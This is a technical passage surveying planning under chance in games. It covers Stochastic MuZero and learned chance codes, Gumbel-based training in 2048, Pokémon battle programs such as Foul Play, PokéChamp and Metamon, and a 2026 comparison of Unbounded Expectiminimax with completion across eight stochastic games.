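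*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) explains the error with a small example. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly bear earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The best policy in the forest, hugging the teddy bear and running from the grizzly bear, earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

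Suppose that in past visits the agent hugged 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzly bears. A model that knows only the sequence "visit, hug" learns the average reward of the visits that ended in a hug. Write s₀ for the start, a₀ for the visit, s₁ for the bear, a₁ for the second action, π for the past policy and R for the reward. The model learns

the sum over s₁ of P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × R(s₁, a₁), divided by the sum over s₁ of P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁).

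For hugging, this is (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.85. The agent expects more than 0.6 and goes to the forest. The value is too high because the agent's past choices decided which bears count in the average. If it now committed itself to a hug before seeing the bear, the average would be

the sum over s₁ of P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × R(s₁, a₁) = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This corrected sum is accurate for a fixed sequence of actions. But like every open-loop plan, it doesn't account for the agent's ability to look at the bear before deciding, so it undervalues the forest.

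To let the plan react, Rezende and colleagues add a variable z that carries some information about what happened. One choice for z is the action that the agent intended before any random exploration changed it. The planner then computes

the sum over z of P(z | s₀, a₀) × the sum over a₁ of ψ(a₁ | s₀, a₀, z) × V(s₀, a₀, z, a₁),

where ψ is the policy under consideration and V is the learned value. In the example, the agent intends to hug on half its visits. Hugging is then worth 0.85, and after an intention to run, running is worth 0. The forest is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the agent stays at home. The result is below 0.5 because the intention is only a 90% reliable sign of which bear the agent met.

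The same bias can arise in 2048. If a player has mostly played "up" after "left" when the new tile landed in a convenient place, the model will associate "left, up" with convenient tile positions. A search that compares several second moves then evaluates each as if the tile had landed where that move works well.

### Why MuZero did better than expected

In the forest example, expectimax with the uncorrected model consistently chose the forest. The uncorrected model also earned less in a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. Even so, MuZero's own search did surprisingly well in random environments, and Rezende and colleagues found four reasons in its search trees:

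- The value after the first action is correct, so it discourages the search from entering a bad branch.
- The learned policy also steers the search away from a bad branch, unless the action leading there is the most probable one.
- The search averages the estimates from all the nodes below an action. The correct first estimate therefore keeps a substantial weight until the program has run many simulations.
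- If the search includes chance nodes, it branches more and stays shallower, so it relies more on the correct first estimate.

The last two reasons suggest that a larger search could make MuZero play worse in a random environment by giving more weight to the biased estimates deeper in the tree.

### Stochastic MuZero

To plan for several possible futures, a program needs a model that can generate them. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, trained a network to describe the environment's response to an action with one of a limited set of codes. Their program searched over both actions and codes. In chess, with the opponent treated as part of the environment, it outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

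Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, combined such codes with afterstates in a program called *Stochastic MuZero*. It keeps MuZero's functions h and f and splits each transition into two steps:

- The *afterstate dynamics* φ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a hidden afterstate. Nothing is random in this step.
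- The *afterstate prediction* ψ takes the afterstate and returns its value and a probability for each chance code. (This ψ has nothing to do with the policy ψ in the forest example.)
- The dynamics g takes the afterstate and one code and returns the next hidden state and the reward.

In 2048, φ represents the slide, and a code can represent "a 2 on the top left square". The codes have no preset meanings. During training, another network, the *encoder*, turns the observation that actually followed into a code. During play, the next observation doesn't exist yet, so the search can't use the encoder and relies on the probabilities from ψ.

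Stochastic MuZero learns the codes with a variant of the *vector-quantized variational autoencoder*, or VQ-VAE. An ordinary VQ-VAE compresses its input by replacing the encoder's output with the nearest vector in a learned list, the *codebook*. A second network, the decoder, then reconstructs the input. Stochastic MuZero instead uses a fixed codebook, in which each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It has no decoder, so the codes need to preserve only what helps predict rewards, values and policies.

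Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post also called *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, gives the part of the training loss that deals with chance. It adds three errors over the steps of a short sequence from a game:

- the error in the predicted value of each afterstate;
- the error in the predicted probabilities of the codes, compared with the code that the encoder chose;
- β times the squared distance between the encoder's output and the chosen code, where β is a constant. This pushes the encoder towards clear choices.

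### How the search uses the codes

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search in which decision nodes and chance nodes alternate. Mononofu (2022), in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, sets out each simulation as follows:

1. At a decision node, the program chooses an action by a rule like AlphaZero's.
2. At a chance node, it draws a code at random according to the probabilities from ψ.
3. When it reaches a node that it hasn't expanded yet, it computes the new hidden state or afterstate and adds a branch for every action or code.
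4. It passes the network's value estimate back up the path.

Because each code leads to its own decision node, the program can learn a different reply for each, which MuZero could not do.

The program checks the real rules only at the root, where it removes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, it depends entirely on what the networks have learned.

### Results in 2048, backgammon and Go

Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in 2048 with about 100 simulations per move, according to Guei. Schrittwieser reports that it strongly outperformed MuZero. According to a summary by He (2022), it also matched or exceeded the performance of AlphaZero, which plans with a perfect simulator. This suggests that the learned model lost little of the information needed for search.

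Stochastic MuZero's standing among 2048 programs depends on how much search the other programs are allowed. Antonoglou and colleagues say its results match or exceed the state of the art. In Guei's comparison, an earlier program by Jaśkowski, which was given the rules, averaged 511,759 points with three plies and 609,104 with one second per move. Stochastic MuZero therefore roughly equalled the three-ply version. Guei's own six-ply program later scored more than 100,000 points higher.

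These scores don't isolate the effect of the learned model, because the programs also trained differently. Guei estimates that the table-based networks may have learned from more than 10^12 states, compared with about 10^11 for Stochastic MuZero.

In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero outperformed GNU Backgammon's "Grandmaster" setting with a much smaller search, and played steadily better with more simulations. The published settings use 1,600 simulations per move and single games without the doubling cube. Schrittwieser puts GNU Backgammon's search at several million positions, which agrees with the 3.5 million leaves of a full three-ply tree. But GNU Backgammon usually skips most replies, so the real difference in search size may be smaller. Counting positions also ignores how long each network takes to evaluate one.

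In Go, Stochastic MuZero played as well as ordinary MuZero. The program could represent many random outcomes per move, and it learned how many to use without being given the number. It used only one in Go, which has no chance element, and 21 in backgammon, one for each distinct roll.

### What a fixed codebook does to the tree

According to Mononofu, the codebook has 32 codes in all the experiments, so a chance node can have at most 32 branches, however many outcomes the real environment has. In a game with 20 moves and a million outcomes per move, 32 codes reduce the branches per ply to 640, and a search of a billion leaves reaches 3.2 plies instead of 1.2.

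Codes also let MCTS search deeper in densely stochastic games. If a move receives 8,000 visits, each of 32 equally likely codes gets about 250 of them.

The codebook had room for every random outcome in both 2048 and backgammon. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls, and in 2048, 16 squares and two kinds of tile make 32 combinations. The results therefore show that the program can learn the random events, but they don't test whether this compression can safely merge them.

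When there are more outcomes than codes, some outcomes must share a code. This is harmless if they have the same best reply and lead to the same result. Otherwise, the search must choose one reply for the whole group, which is open-loop planning within that group. MuZero's bias can also return. If both bears in the forest shared a code, a model trained on the past visits would again value "visit, hug" at 0.85.

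Rezende and colleagues had already warned of this for a related model that sorted observations into clusters and used the cluster number as z. If observations contain many irrelevant details, such a model might need an unrealistically large number of clusters. Stochastic MuZero avoids part of this problem because its codes don't have to reproduce the observation. A rare event may still cause trouble, because few examples of it appear in training and giving it a separate code does little to improve the program's overall predictions.

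An even smaller set of codes can work in some problems. If z is the agent's intended action, a chance node in 2048 needs at most four branches, one for each slide direction. The search can then distinguish random outcomes only to the extent that the agent's past policy responded to them differently.

### Learning with three simulations per move

Stochastic MuZero used 100 simulations for every move of its training games, which makes training slow. Guei combined it with Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to learn from very few simulations. At the root, Gumbel MuZero works as follows:

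1. It takes the learned policy's score for each action on a logarithmic scale and adds a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution. It keeps the m actions with the highest totals.
2. It divides the simulations among these actions in rounds and drops the weaker ones after each round.
3. It plays the action with the highest sum of the policy score, the same random number and a rescaled estimate of the action's value.

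In theory, this choice improves on the learned policy even when the program examines only a few actions. Below the root, the combined program handles afterstates and codes as Stochastic MuZero does.

| Program | Simulations per training move | Training states | Simulations per move in test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero | 100 | 10^10 | about 100 | about 250,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 100 | 10^11 | about 100 | about 510,000 |
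| Combined program | 3 | 10^10 | 3 | 359,721 |
| Combined program | 3 | 10^10 | 50 | 394,645 |

The combined program trained on the same number of states as Stochastic MuZero, used 3% as many simulations per training move, and scored over 100,000 points more. The networks and other settings differed, so the Gumbel method may not explain the whole gap. In Guei's direct comparison, Stochastic MuZero failed to learn with two to four simulations per move, began to learn with 16, and matched the combined program with 50.

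Increasing the number of simulations from 3 to 50 after training raised the combined program's score by about 10%. But more simulations during training made the program worse, and versions trained with 2 to 4 beat those trained with 16 or 50. Guei saw a similar decline when training table-based networks with ordinary MCTS, where roughly 50 to 100 simulations worked best. Guei suspects that the randomness of 2048 is responsible but leaves the cause open. The decline with ordinary MCTS can't come from a faulty learned model, because that search used the exact rules.

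### Measuring difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle

A program that learns random games quickly can also help compare versions of a game. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a related program, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, to test how rule changes affect difficulty.

In Tetris Block Puzzle, the player places blocks of four squares on an 8 × 8 grid. A full line disappears and earns a point. Each turn, the player chooses one of h available blocks, which can't be rotated, and a random block replaces it. The classic rules have h = 3. Wang and colleagues added a preview of the next p blocks.

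The tree is much wider than in 2048. On an empty grid, most blocks fit in 42 places, so three different blocks allow about 126 moves. If all seven Tetris shapes can appear in any orientation, there are 19 possible new blocks and about 2,400 branches per ply. A search of a billion leaves would be less than three plies deep. With few simulations per move, the program still averaged 6,544 points under the classic rules, close to the limit of 6,750 at which the researchers ended each game.

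| Available blocks (h) | Average reward | Training rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | did not converge |
| 2 | 4,126.1 | 160 |
| 3 | 6,544.0 | 61 |

Convergence here means reaching the maximum reward in three consecutive training rounds out of 500. Previewing more blocks also raised the reward and sped up learning, but less than making more blocks available did.

The preview best isolates the effect of randomness in the study because it lets the player see some of the blocks before choosing a move without changing their probabilities. Extra available blocks isolate it less well because they also give the player more moves and more ways to avoid a block that doesn't fit.

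Wang and colleagues also added five-square blocks shaped like a U, V, X or T. Every addition lowered the reward. With two available blocks and no preview, the program never converged when two new shapes were added at once. The T caused the greatest slowdown, although the U and V have as many orientations and so add the same number of random outcomes. The game's difficulty therefore depends on how hard the shapes are to place as well as on the number of outcomes.

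These measurements cover difficulty for one kind of program, and people may find other rules harder. Wang and colleagues plan to test human players as well. The reward limit also hides differences among the easiest versions.

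## Pokémon battles: thousands of outcomes per turn

Competitive Pokémon is a two-player game that people mostly play on the website Pokémon Showdown. In the standard format, each player brings six Pokémon and has one on the field. Every turn, both players secretly choose either one of their active Pokémon's four moves or a switch to one of the other five Pokémon. The game then carries out both actions. Most moves reduce the target's hit points (HP), and a Pokémon with no HP left faints. A player loses when their whole team has fainted.

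A move may miss, and if it hits, the damage is random. The game multiplies the damage by a random percentage and normally doubles it for a critical hit, according to *The Complete Damage Formula for Diamond & Pearl*, a guide from Smogon, the main fan community for competitive play. Patrick Mariglia, who wrote a strong battle program, explains in *Foul Play* that the percentage has 16 equally likely values, from 85 to 100, and that about 5% of hits are critical.

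### Counting one turn

A damaging move that can miss has 33 possible outcomes: 16 ordinary damage values, 16 critical-hit values and a miss. A player with four such moves and five possible switches, each with a single outcome, has 4 × 33 + 5 = 137 combinations of action and outcome. With two players, a turn has up to 137² = 18,769 combinations.

| Turns | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
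| 1 | 81 | 18,769 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 352 million |
| 3 | 531,441 | 6.6 trillion |

Nearly all the outcomes come from the 16 cases in which both players attack, with 33 × 33 = 1,089 outcomes each.

Both players act in each turn, so one turn corresponds to two plies. Two plies give 1,225 positions in chess and 176,400 in backgammon, and Pokémon falls between them. A search of a billion leaves reaches 2.1 turns, compared with 4.7 if nothing were random. At a million leaves per second, searching two turns takes almost six minutes. Showdown's clock gives each player 150 seconds for the whole battle, plus up to 15 seconds per turn, so a full-width search in live play can look only one turn ahead.

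The true number can be higher or lower. If each move also has a chance of a side effect, such as lowering the target's defence, it has 65 outcomes, and two such moves have up to 65² = 4,225 combinations. The number is lower when a move can't miss or deals no damage, or when a Pokémon faints before it can act.

### Merging damage values

Many of these outcomes are identical. If an attack deals at most 10 damage and the game rounds down, the 16 percentages produce only 8, 9 or 10 points of damage. All rolls that exceed the target's remaining HP also have the same result. A program can merge such outcomes and add their probabilities without changing the average.

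Mariglia's program, also called Foul Play, merges more outcomes. It separates the damage rolls that knock out the target from those that don't, and replaces each group with its average. In one example, the target has 191 HP left and 12 of the 16 rolls knock it out. The other four deal 184, 186, 188 or 190 damage, and the program treats them all as 187. If each move has only three outcomes left (a miss, a knock-out and a hit that the target survives), a turn has (4 × 3 + 5)² = 289 outcomes. A search tree with a billion leaves then covers 3.7 turns.

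Averaging damage makes a search's predictions less accurate on later turns. Suppose an attack deals 85 to 100 points, with each value equally likely, and the target has 195 HP. Two hits knock it out in 21 of the 256 possible cases, or about 8% of the time. If the search replaces the first hit's damage with the average, 92.5, the target has 102.5 HP left. No second hit can remove that much, so the search calculates a zero chance of a knockout.

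*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) avoids this error by storing the whole range of remaining HP in one state and splitting the state only when a roll could decide a knock-out. Yu's program plays the official doubles format, in which each side has two Pokémon on the field. Without this merging, four damaging moves with 33 outcomes each would give about 1.2 million outcomes for one combination of choices. In tests on 500 random opening turns, merging left a median of 9 outcomes and a maximum of 18,176.

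Yu also compared listing the merged outcomes with sampling them. In the table, "misplaced" is the share of probability a method assigned to the wrong outcomes.

| Method | Mean time | Probability covered | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 9.9 ms | 100% | 0% |
| At most 32 branches | 1.0 ms | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| 16 samples | 1.3 ms | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| 64 samples | 4.9 ms | 98.4% | 4.8% |
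| 256 samples | 19.4 ms | 99.7% | 2.8% |

Once outcomes were merged, a capped list of them was faster and more accurate than any of the samples. On the turn with the most distinct outcomes, 960, even 256 samples missed 17% of the probability. The test measures how well each method recovers the probabilities, but a search may still find the right move with less accurate probabilities, as in the game of Pig.

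For the main training run, Yu kept at most eight branches and dropped any with a probability below 2%. This retained 97% of the probability in the test turns, but it removed some rare combinations. For example, a critical hit that also triggers a side effect with a 20% chance has a probability of about 1%.

### PokéChamp: a language model inside minimax

A program can also reduce the number of actions it considers. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, in three parts of a minimax search:

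1. The model proposes a few actions for the player. The program adds the best attack according to a damage calculator and a switch recommended by a rule-based bot.
2. The model predicts the opponent's likely actions. Statistics from past battles fill in the hidden details of the opposing team.
3. After k turns, the model scores the position, considering factors such as speed and the number of Pokémon left.

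The language model needs no extra training. Karten and colleagues give no value for k, but they say the time limit restricts how far ahead the program can look. With three actions per side, for instance, the tree would have 9 branches per turn and 729 leaves after three turns.

The tree is this small partly because PokéChamp replaces random results with their expected value instead of adding chance nodes. An attack that deals 100 damage and hits 70% of the time counts as 70 damage. In the search, a target with 80 HP would survive this attack with 10 HP, although the real attack knocks it out 70% of the time.

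Karten and colleagues tested the program in Generation 9 OU. A generation is the set of rules from one release of the commercial games, and OU ("OverUsed") is the most popular format in which players build their own teams. The table gives win rates against Abyssal, a rule-based bot.

| Program | Language model | Wins against Abyssal |
|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp | GPT-4o | 84% |
| PokéChamp | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 56% |
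| Damage calculator alone | none | 44% |
| PokéLLMon | GPT-4o | 40% |
| Always the most powerful move | none | 16% |

PokéLLMon is an earlier program that uses a language model to choose moves without searching. According to *PokeLLMon* (2024), it won 49% of 105 battles against players on Showdown's ranked ladder. PokéChamp beat it 76% of the time with GPT-4o and 64% with the much smaller Llama model. Some of these win rates may come from as few as 25 games. If so, the standard error would be 7 to 10 percentage points, and the 64% could be due to chance.

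The comparison with PokéLLMon doesn't isolate the effect of search either. Both programs used GPT-4o, but PokéChamp also had the damage calculator and the battle statistics.

In September 2024, PokéChamp passed 1300 Elo after 50 ladder games against people. It ran out of time in about a third of the games and won 76% of the rest, so it won roughly half overall. The published rating of 1300 to 1500, which would put it in the top 10% to 30% of players, is an estimate that excludes the games it lost on time. A faster version's rating stayed between 1150 and 1310 in March 2025.

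PokéChamp did badly against defensive teams that win slowly and against opponents who switched often. In one battle, it kept choosing the same attack while the opponent alternated between two Pokémon that resisted it. Karten and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the short look-ahead and the difficulty of predicting the opponent. In their tests on recorded battles, the model's top prediction matched the opponent's action only 13% to 16% of the time, and minimax cannot account for a reply that the model leaves out.

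### Learning to play without search

Metamon does no search. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained its neural networks on about 475,000 recorded human battles from the four oldest generations. Showdown's records contain only what a spectator could see, so the researchers first reconstructed each player's view, using statistics to fill in the unrevealed parts of the teams.

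The network receives a description of every turn so far and directly selects one of nine actions. It learns by a form of temporal-difference learning, so its value estimates average over the random results in the recorded battles, as TD-Gammon's did over dice rolls. It must also infer the opposing team from earlier turns, because each turn's description covers only the opponent's active Pokémon.

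The largest network trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a random ladder opponent (Showdown's *GXE* rating), depending on the generation. Adding millions of recorded games between versions of the program to the training data raised this estimate to between 64% and 80%, which put the program in the top 10% of active players.

Grigsby and colleagues also ran 300 battles per generation between Metamon and Foul Play. Metamon matched Foul Play in Generations 3 and 4 and beat it in Generations 1 and 2, where battles last longer. Good play in this random game therefore does not require search during the battle. But these matches used a version of Foul Play from early 2025, soon after it gained support for the old generations.

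### Search engines that sample

Foul Play originally used expectiminimax, which could look no more than about five turns ahead even with merged damage values. Mariglia replaced it with MCTS, which samples one outcome for each pair of actions. It looks ten or more turns ahead in promising lines and only two or three in others. It scores the position at the end of each line with a handwritten evaluation function.

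To handle hidden teams, the program draws several possible versions of the opposing team from usage statistics and runs a search for each. It narrows the possibilities during the battle, for example by inferring a limit on the opposing Pokémon's speed from the order in which the two Pokémon act.

Wang (2024), in *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning*, combined MCTS with a network trained through self-play. The program reached eighth place on the Generation 4 ladder for random battles, a format in which the website assigns the teams. Foul Play later reached third place on the same ladder without a learned evaluation function.

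### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest direct comparison, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. More than 100 teams took part across its two tracks, one for battles and one for completing part of a Pokémon adventure game. The battle finals went to the first program to win 50 games.

| Format | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
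|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 OU | PA-Agent (learned, no search) | 4thLesson (learned, no search) | 50–28 |
| Generation 9 OU | Foul Play (MCTS) | Q (learned, no search) | 50–14 |

Foul Play finished first in the Generation 9 qualifying round but only eighth in Generation 1. The learned programs had a stronger starting point in Generation 1, so these results don't necessarily show that search suits newer generations better. Most qualifying teams built on Metamon networks that the organizers had released, and the best of these networks had a GXE of 77% against humans in Generation 1 but only 50% in Generation 9.

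By December 2025, a newer Metamon network had reached 82% in Generation 1 and 71% in Generation 9. Mariglia reports 80% for Foul Play in Generation 9, so the gap between the two had narrowed in that generation.

All the leading entries used search or reinforcement learning, and none relied mainly on a language model. Time pressure explains part of this, since programs with language models often switched to simpler methods or lost on time. The organizers have since added a ladder with almost unlimited thinking time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 language models on it, generated an average of 54 tokens (word fragments) per turn at about 7 cents per game. GPT-5.2, in second place, generated 4,270 tokens per turn at $1.25 per game. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

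Later in 2026, a program called *Jaxcalibur* reached first place on the Generation 9 random-battle ladder, with a GXE of 95.3%. A skilled program can therefore beat nearly everyone on that ladder despite the randomness. By then, several bots had done so well that Smogon published an *Initial policy on bots*.

### Chance, hidden teams and simultaneous moves

Chance is only one reason Pokémon battles are difficult to search. It raises the number of results per turn from 81 to 18,769, but merging removes most of this increase. Hidden teams and simultaneous moves would still make search difficult if every attack did fixed damage.

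Hidden information can enlarge the search as much as chance does. If each of six opposing Pokémon has ten possible configurations, there are a million possible teams. Unlike a damage roll, the team is fixed before the battle, and a player can learn about it. A program that searches each sampled team separately plans as if that team were certain, so it can undervalue moves that reveal information, as hindsight optimization does.

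Foul Play performs better on the ladder in random battles, where each Pokémon often has fewer than a dozen possible configurations, than in OU. Its GXE is 88% in random battles and 80% in OU in Generation 9, and 82% and 71% in Generation 3. Mariglia attributes the difference to better information about the opposing team, but Grigsby and colleagues note that random battles attract more casual players, which may explain part of it.

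Simultaneous moves can require players to choose at random. Suppose one attack works only if the opponent stays in and another works only if the opponent switches. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Choosing each attack with equal probability guarantees an average of 0.5. PokéChamp's minimax assumes that the opponent sees the choice before replying, so it would value both attacks at 0. PokéChamp also never randomizes its actions, which makes it easier to predict. In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp discovered that it handled frequent switching badly and exploited this.

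Yu's program uses *counterfactual regret minimization*, which repeatedly adjusts how often each side chooses each action until neither can gain much by changing. Yu compared it with Foul Play's selection rule, which picks each side's action separately using a version of UCT. With the same network, the two methods were about equal over 2,048 games. Yu then tested both against an opponent that knew the program's strategy and the hidden team choices. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the UCT version and 49.6% against the regret-minimization version. An ordinary match between two programs can therefore fail to reveal a weakness that an adaptive opponent would exploit.

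### The same network with and without search

Most of the matches above compare programs that differ in training, evaluation and knowledge of the game, so they can't show how much search contributes. Yu's experiments isolate its effect better because they vary the search while keeping the network fixed. In the doubles format, every version of the program with search beat its own network playing alone. Even a one-turn search with a simple count of material won 71% of its games against the networks without search.

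With four times as many positions to search, the program was about even with its normal version, winning 50.8% of battles. When it also considered more actions and calculated each decision more thoroughly, its win rate rose to 63.7%. These searches still had a median depth of only two or three turns.

The gain was less clear against people. With its normal search, which took a median of 2.7 seconds per decision, Yu's program won 44 of 75 best-of-three matches on the doubles ladder. With a larger search that took 23 seconds, it won 45 of 75. Its win rate in individual games was 2.9 percentage points higher with the larger search, but the standard error of this difference is about 5 points. Both versions settled at 1350 to 1400 Elo.

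Yu found that the network rated early positions too highly, and neither more training nor deeper search corrected this. Yu suspects that chance is the cause, because each turn can have hundreds of outcomes, which makes one battle's result weak evidence of the value of its early positions. Tesauro found that dice helped TD-Gammon learn, but the value of a backgammon position changes gradually. In Pokémon, a single critical hit can remove a key team member, so a network may need many more games to learn a position's average result.

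## Eight games of chance compared in 2026

Most of the results so far come from a single game, and the competing programs often differed in their evaluation functions as well as their search methods. In *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, published on November 19, 2026, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave gave every method that uses an evaluation function the same learned ones and compared the methods in eight games. Backgammon, Can't Stop and EinStein würfelt nicht! have already come up. The other five are:

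- *Azul*. Players take coloured tiles from five groups of four, drawn at random, and arrange them on their own boards to score points.
- *Kingdomino*. Players choose from four randomly drawn dominoes and place them in a 5 × 5 grid. Whoever takes a more valuable domino chooses later in the next round.
- *Mighty Duel Kingdomino*. This is the same game on a 7 × 7 grid.
- *Martian Dice*. A player rolls 13 dice, sets aside the tanks and one other kind of symbol, and decides whether to roll the rest. The turn scores nothing if it ends with more tanks than death rays.
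- *Shogun*. Each piece on an 8 × 8 board shows how far it can move, and this number changes at random after every move.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave used 10,000 random matches to estimate how much of each game tree's growth comes from chance. They divided the sum of the logarithms of the branching factors at chance nodes by the same sum over all nodes. The share is 28% in Shogun, 52% in backgammon and 86% in Martian Dice. By the depth formula in the first section, a full-width search of Martian Dice reaches about 14% of the depth it would reach with the same moves and no dice.

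### Unbounded Expectiminimax

The study's new method extends *Unbounded Minimax*, a search from 1996 that has no fixed depth and always continues the line of play that currently looks best. Cohen-Solal explains in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) that programmers rarely used it because it plays worse than other searches when the evaluation function is poor. The program Athénan revived it with learned evaluation functions and has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad.

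*Unbounded Expectiminimax* adds chance nodes. It repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the root, it follows the move with the highest value at Max's nodes and the lowest at Min's.
2. At each chance node, it draws one outcome according to the probabilities.
3. When it reaches a state that it has not expanded yet, it adds the state to the tree and applies the evaluation function to all of the state's children.
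4. It updates the values on the way back to the root by the expectiminimax rule, with a weighted average of all outcomes at each chance node.

The average in step 4 is exact in that it uses the true probabilities and includes every outcome. It uses first estimates for outcomes that the search has not drawn yet.

Suppose Max can choose between moves A and B. Move A has two equally likely outcomes, with estimates of 6 and 2, so it is worth 4, while B is worth 3.5. The program follows A and samples the second outcome, where Min has two replies that the evaluation function rates at 0 and 5. Min would choose the 0, so the outcome's value falls from 2 to 0 and the value of A falls to (6 + 0)/2 = 3. Since B is now worth more than A, the next iteration follows B.

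MCTS would average the results of its simulations, so if it drew the second outcome three times out of four, that outcome would make up three quarters of A's average instead of half. MCTS also has an exploration term that makes it try B occasionally even while A looks better. Unbounded Expectiminimax has no such term and no constant to tune, but if the evaluation function underrates B and A's value stays higher, the program never searches B further to correct the error.

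### What one iteration requires

In backgammon, an iteration of Unbounded Expectiminimax evaluates about 20 positions if it adds a decision node and 21 if it adds a chance node. Classic expectiminimax needs 8,400 evaluations to complete two plies. Unbounded Expectiminimax can run about 400 iterations with the same number, and it can stop after any of them and play its best move. An iteration of MCTS with a learned evaluation usually evaluates only the state it adds. MCTS with random playouts evaluates no positions, but each iteration has to play the game to the end.

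Cohen-Solal and Cazenave write that the number of states expanded per iteration doesn't depend on the branching factor. However, every child of a new state needs an evaluation, so the number of evaluations does depend on it. In a game with a million outcomes per chance node, adding one such node would take a million evaluations. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023) had already described this drawback of a related search in *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*. The method is therefore poorly suited to densely stochastic games, unless the program can split a random event into smaller steps, such as drawing tiles one at a time.

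### Completion

A search that always follows the best value can get stuck. Suppose one of Max's moves leads to a guaranteed draw, worth 0, and the evaluation function wrongly scores a winning move at −0.2. The draw's value stays at 0, so every iteration follows the drawing move and never examines the winning one.

*Completion* prevents this by marking states as solved. A state is solved if the game has ended there. A decision node is solved if one of its moves is a proven win for the player to move, or if all its moves are solved. The search then ignores solved states and uses its iterations on the others. In the example, it would search the second move.

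For games without chance, the program stores three numbers for each state: the proven result (0 if there is none yet), the estimated value, and whether the state is solved. It ranks moves by proven result and then by estimate, so proven wins always come first and proven losses last. Cohen-Solal proved that, with completion, the search finds a best strategy in finite time in any such game. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) describes labelled RTDP, which applied the idea earlier to one-player problems and stops updating states once it has marked them as solved.

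Dice make states harder to solve, because the value of a chance node is exact only once all its outcomes are solved.

### The matches

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave trained 30 evaluation functions for each game through self-play. Training each function took 10 days on one graphics processor, or about six and a half years of processor time for all 240. Every method played 1,800 matches per game, enough to pair each of its 30 functions with each of the opponent's 30, once from each seat.

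The opponent was always classic expectiminimax with *batching*, which evaluates all the children of a state at once on the graphics processor. The tested programs didn't use batching because MCTS can't. Both sides had 10 seconds per move in the first series of matches and 1 second in the second.

Scores run from −100, for losing every match, to 100, for winning every match. If there are no draws, a score of 6.8 means winning 53.4% of matches and a score of −55.7 means winning 22%.

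| Method | 10 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Expectiminimax with completion | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, playing the most visited move | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Classic expectiminimax with completion | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Unbounded Expectiminimax | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Classic expectiminimax | −6.0 | −5.1 |
| MCTS with learned evaluation | −7.2 | −11.1 |
| Open-loop MCTS with learned evaluation | −19.3 | −24.5 |
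| MCTS with random playouts | −55.7 | −70.2 |

Each mean has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. Classic expectiminimax scores below zero against itself because only the opponent used batching, which adds about 6 points.

With completion, Unbounded Expectiminimax finished 12.8 points ahead of classic expectiminimax at 10 seconds, but the change in search order explains only part of that lead. Without completion, the lead was 3.3 points. Completion added 9.5 points to Unbounded Expectiminimax, 5.0 to the classic search and only 0.4 to MCTS.

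Completion helped most in Azul, where Unbounded Expectiminimax rose from −18 to 4, and in Kingdomino, where it rose from 1 to 19. In both games, nothing random happens after the last tiles are drawn, so the search can probably solve many endings exactly. In backgammon, where players roll dice until the last move, completion made no measurable difference.

Playing the most visited move instead of the one with the highest value is a big improvement in games without chance. In the games compared here, it helped on average only at 1 second. At 10 seconds, it raised the score in Azul from 4 to 20 but lowered it in EinStein würfelt nicht! from −3 to −23. This drop occurred only with completion; without it, the same rule scored −3. Perhaps the search stops visiting a good move once it has solved that move, so another ends up with more visits.

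### Results by game

Two versions of MCTS have the same label in the study's per-game tables. The second row's scores average −19.25 at 10 seconds and −24.5 at 1 second, which match the overall means for the open-loop version. The table below shows the 10-second scores, most of which have a margin of error of about 4 points.

| Game | Share of chance | Unbounded, with completion | Classic | MCTS, learned | MCTS, open-loop | MCTS, random |
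|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shogun | 28% | 19 | −26 | −62 | −82 | −97 |
| Kingdomino | 45% | 19 | 3 | −6 | −23 | −23 |
| Mighty Duel Kingdomino | 48% | 9 | −6 | −1 | −17 | −78 |
| Azul | 52% | 4 | −13 | 20 | 15 | −97 |
| Backgammon | 52% | 2 | −7 | −10 | −26 | −94 |
| EinStein würfelt nicht! | 63% | −3 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −10 |
| Can't Stop | 71% | 6 | −4 | 1 | 4 | −7 |
| Martian Dice | 86% | −1 | 1 | −2 | −21 | −40 |

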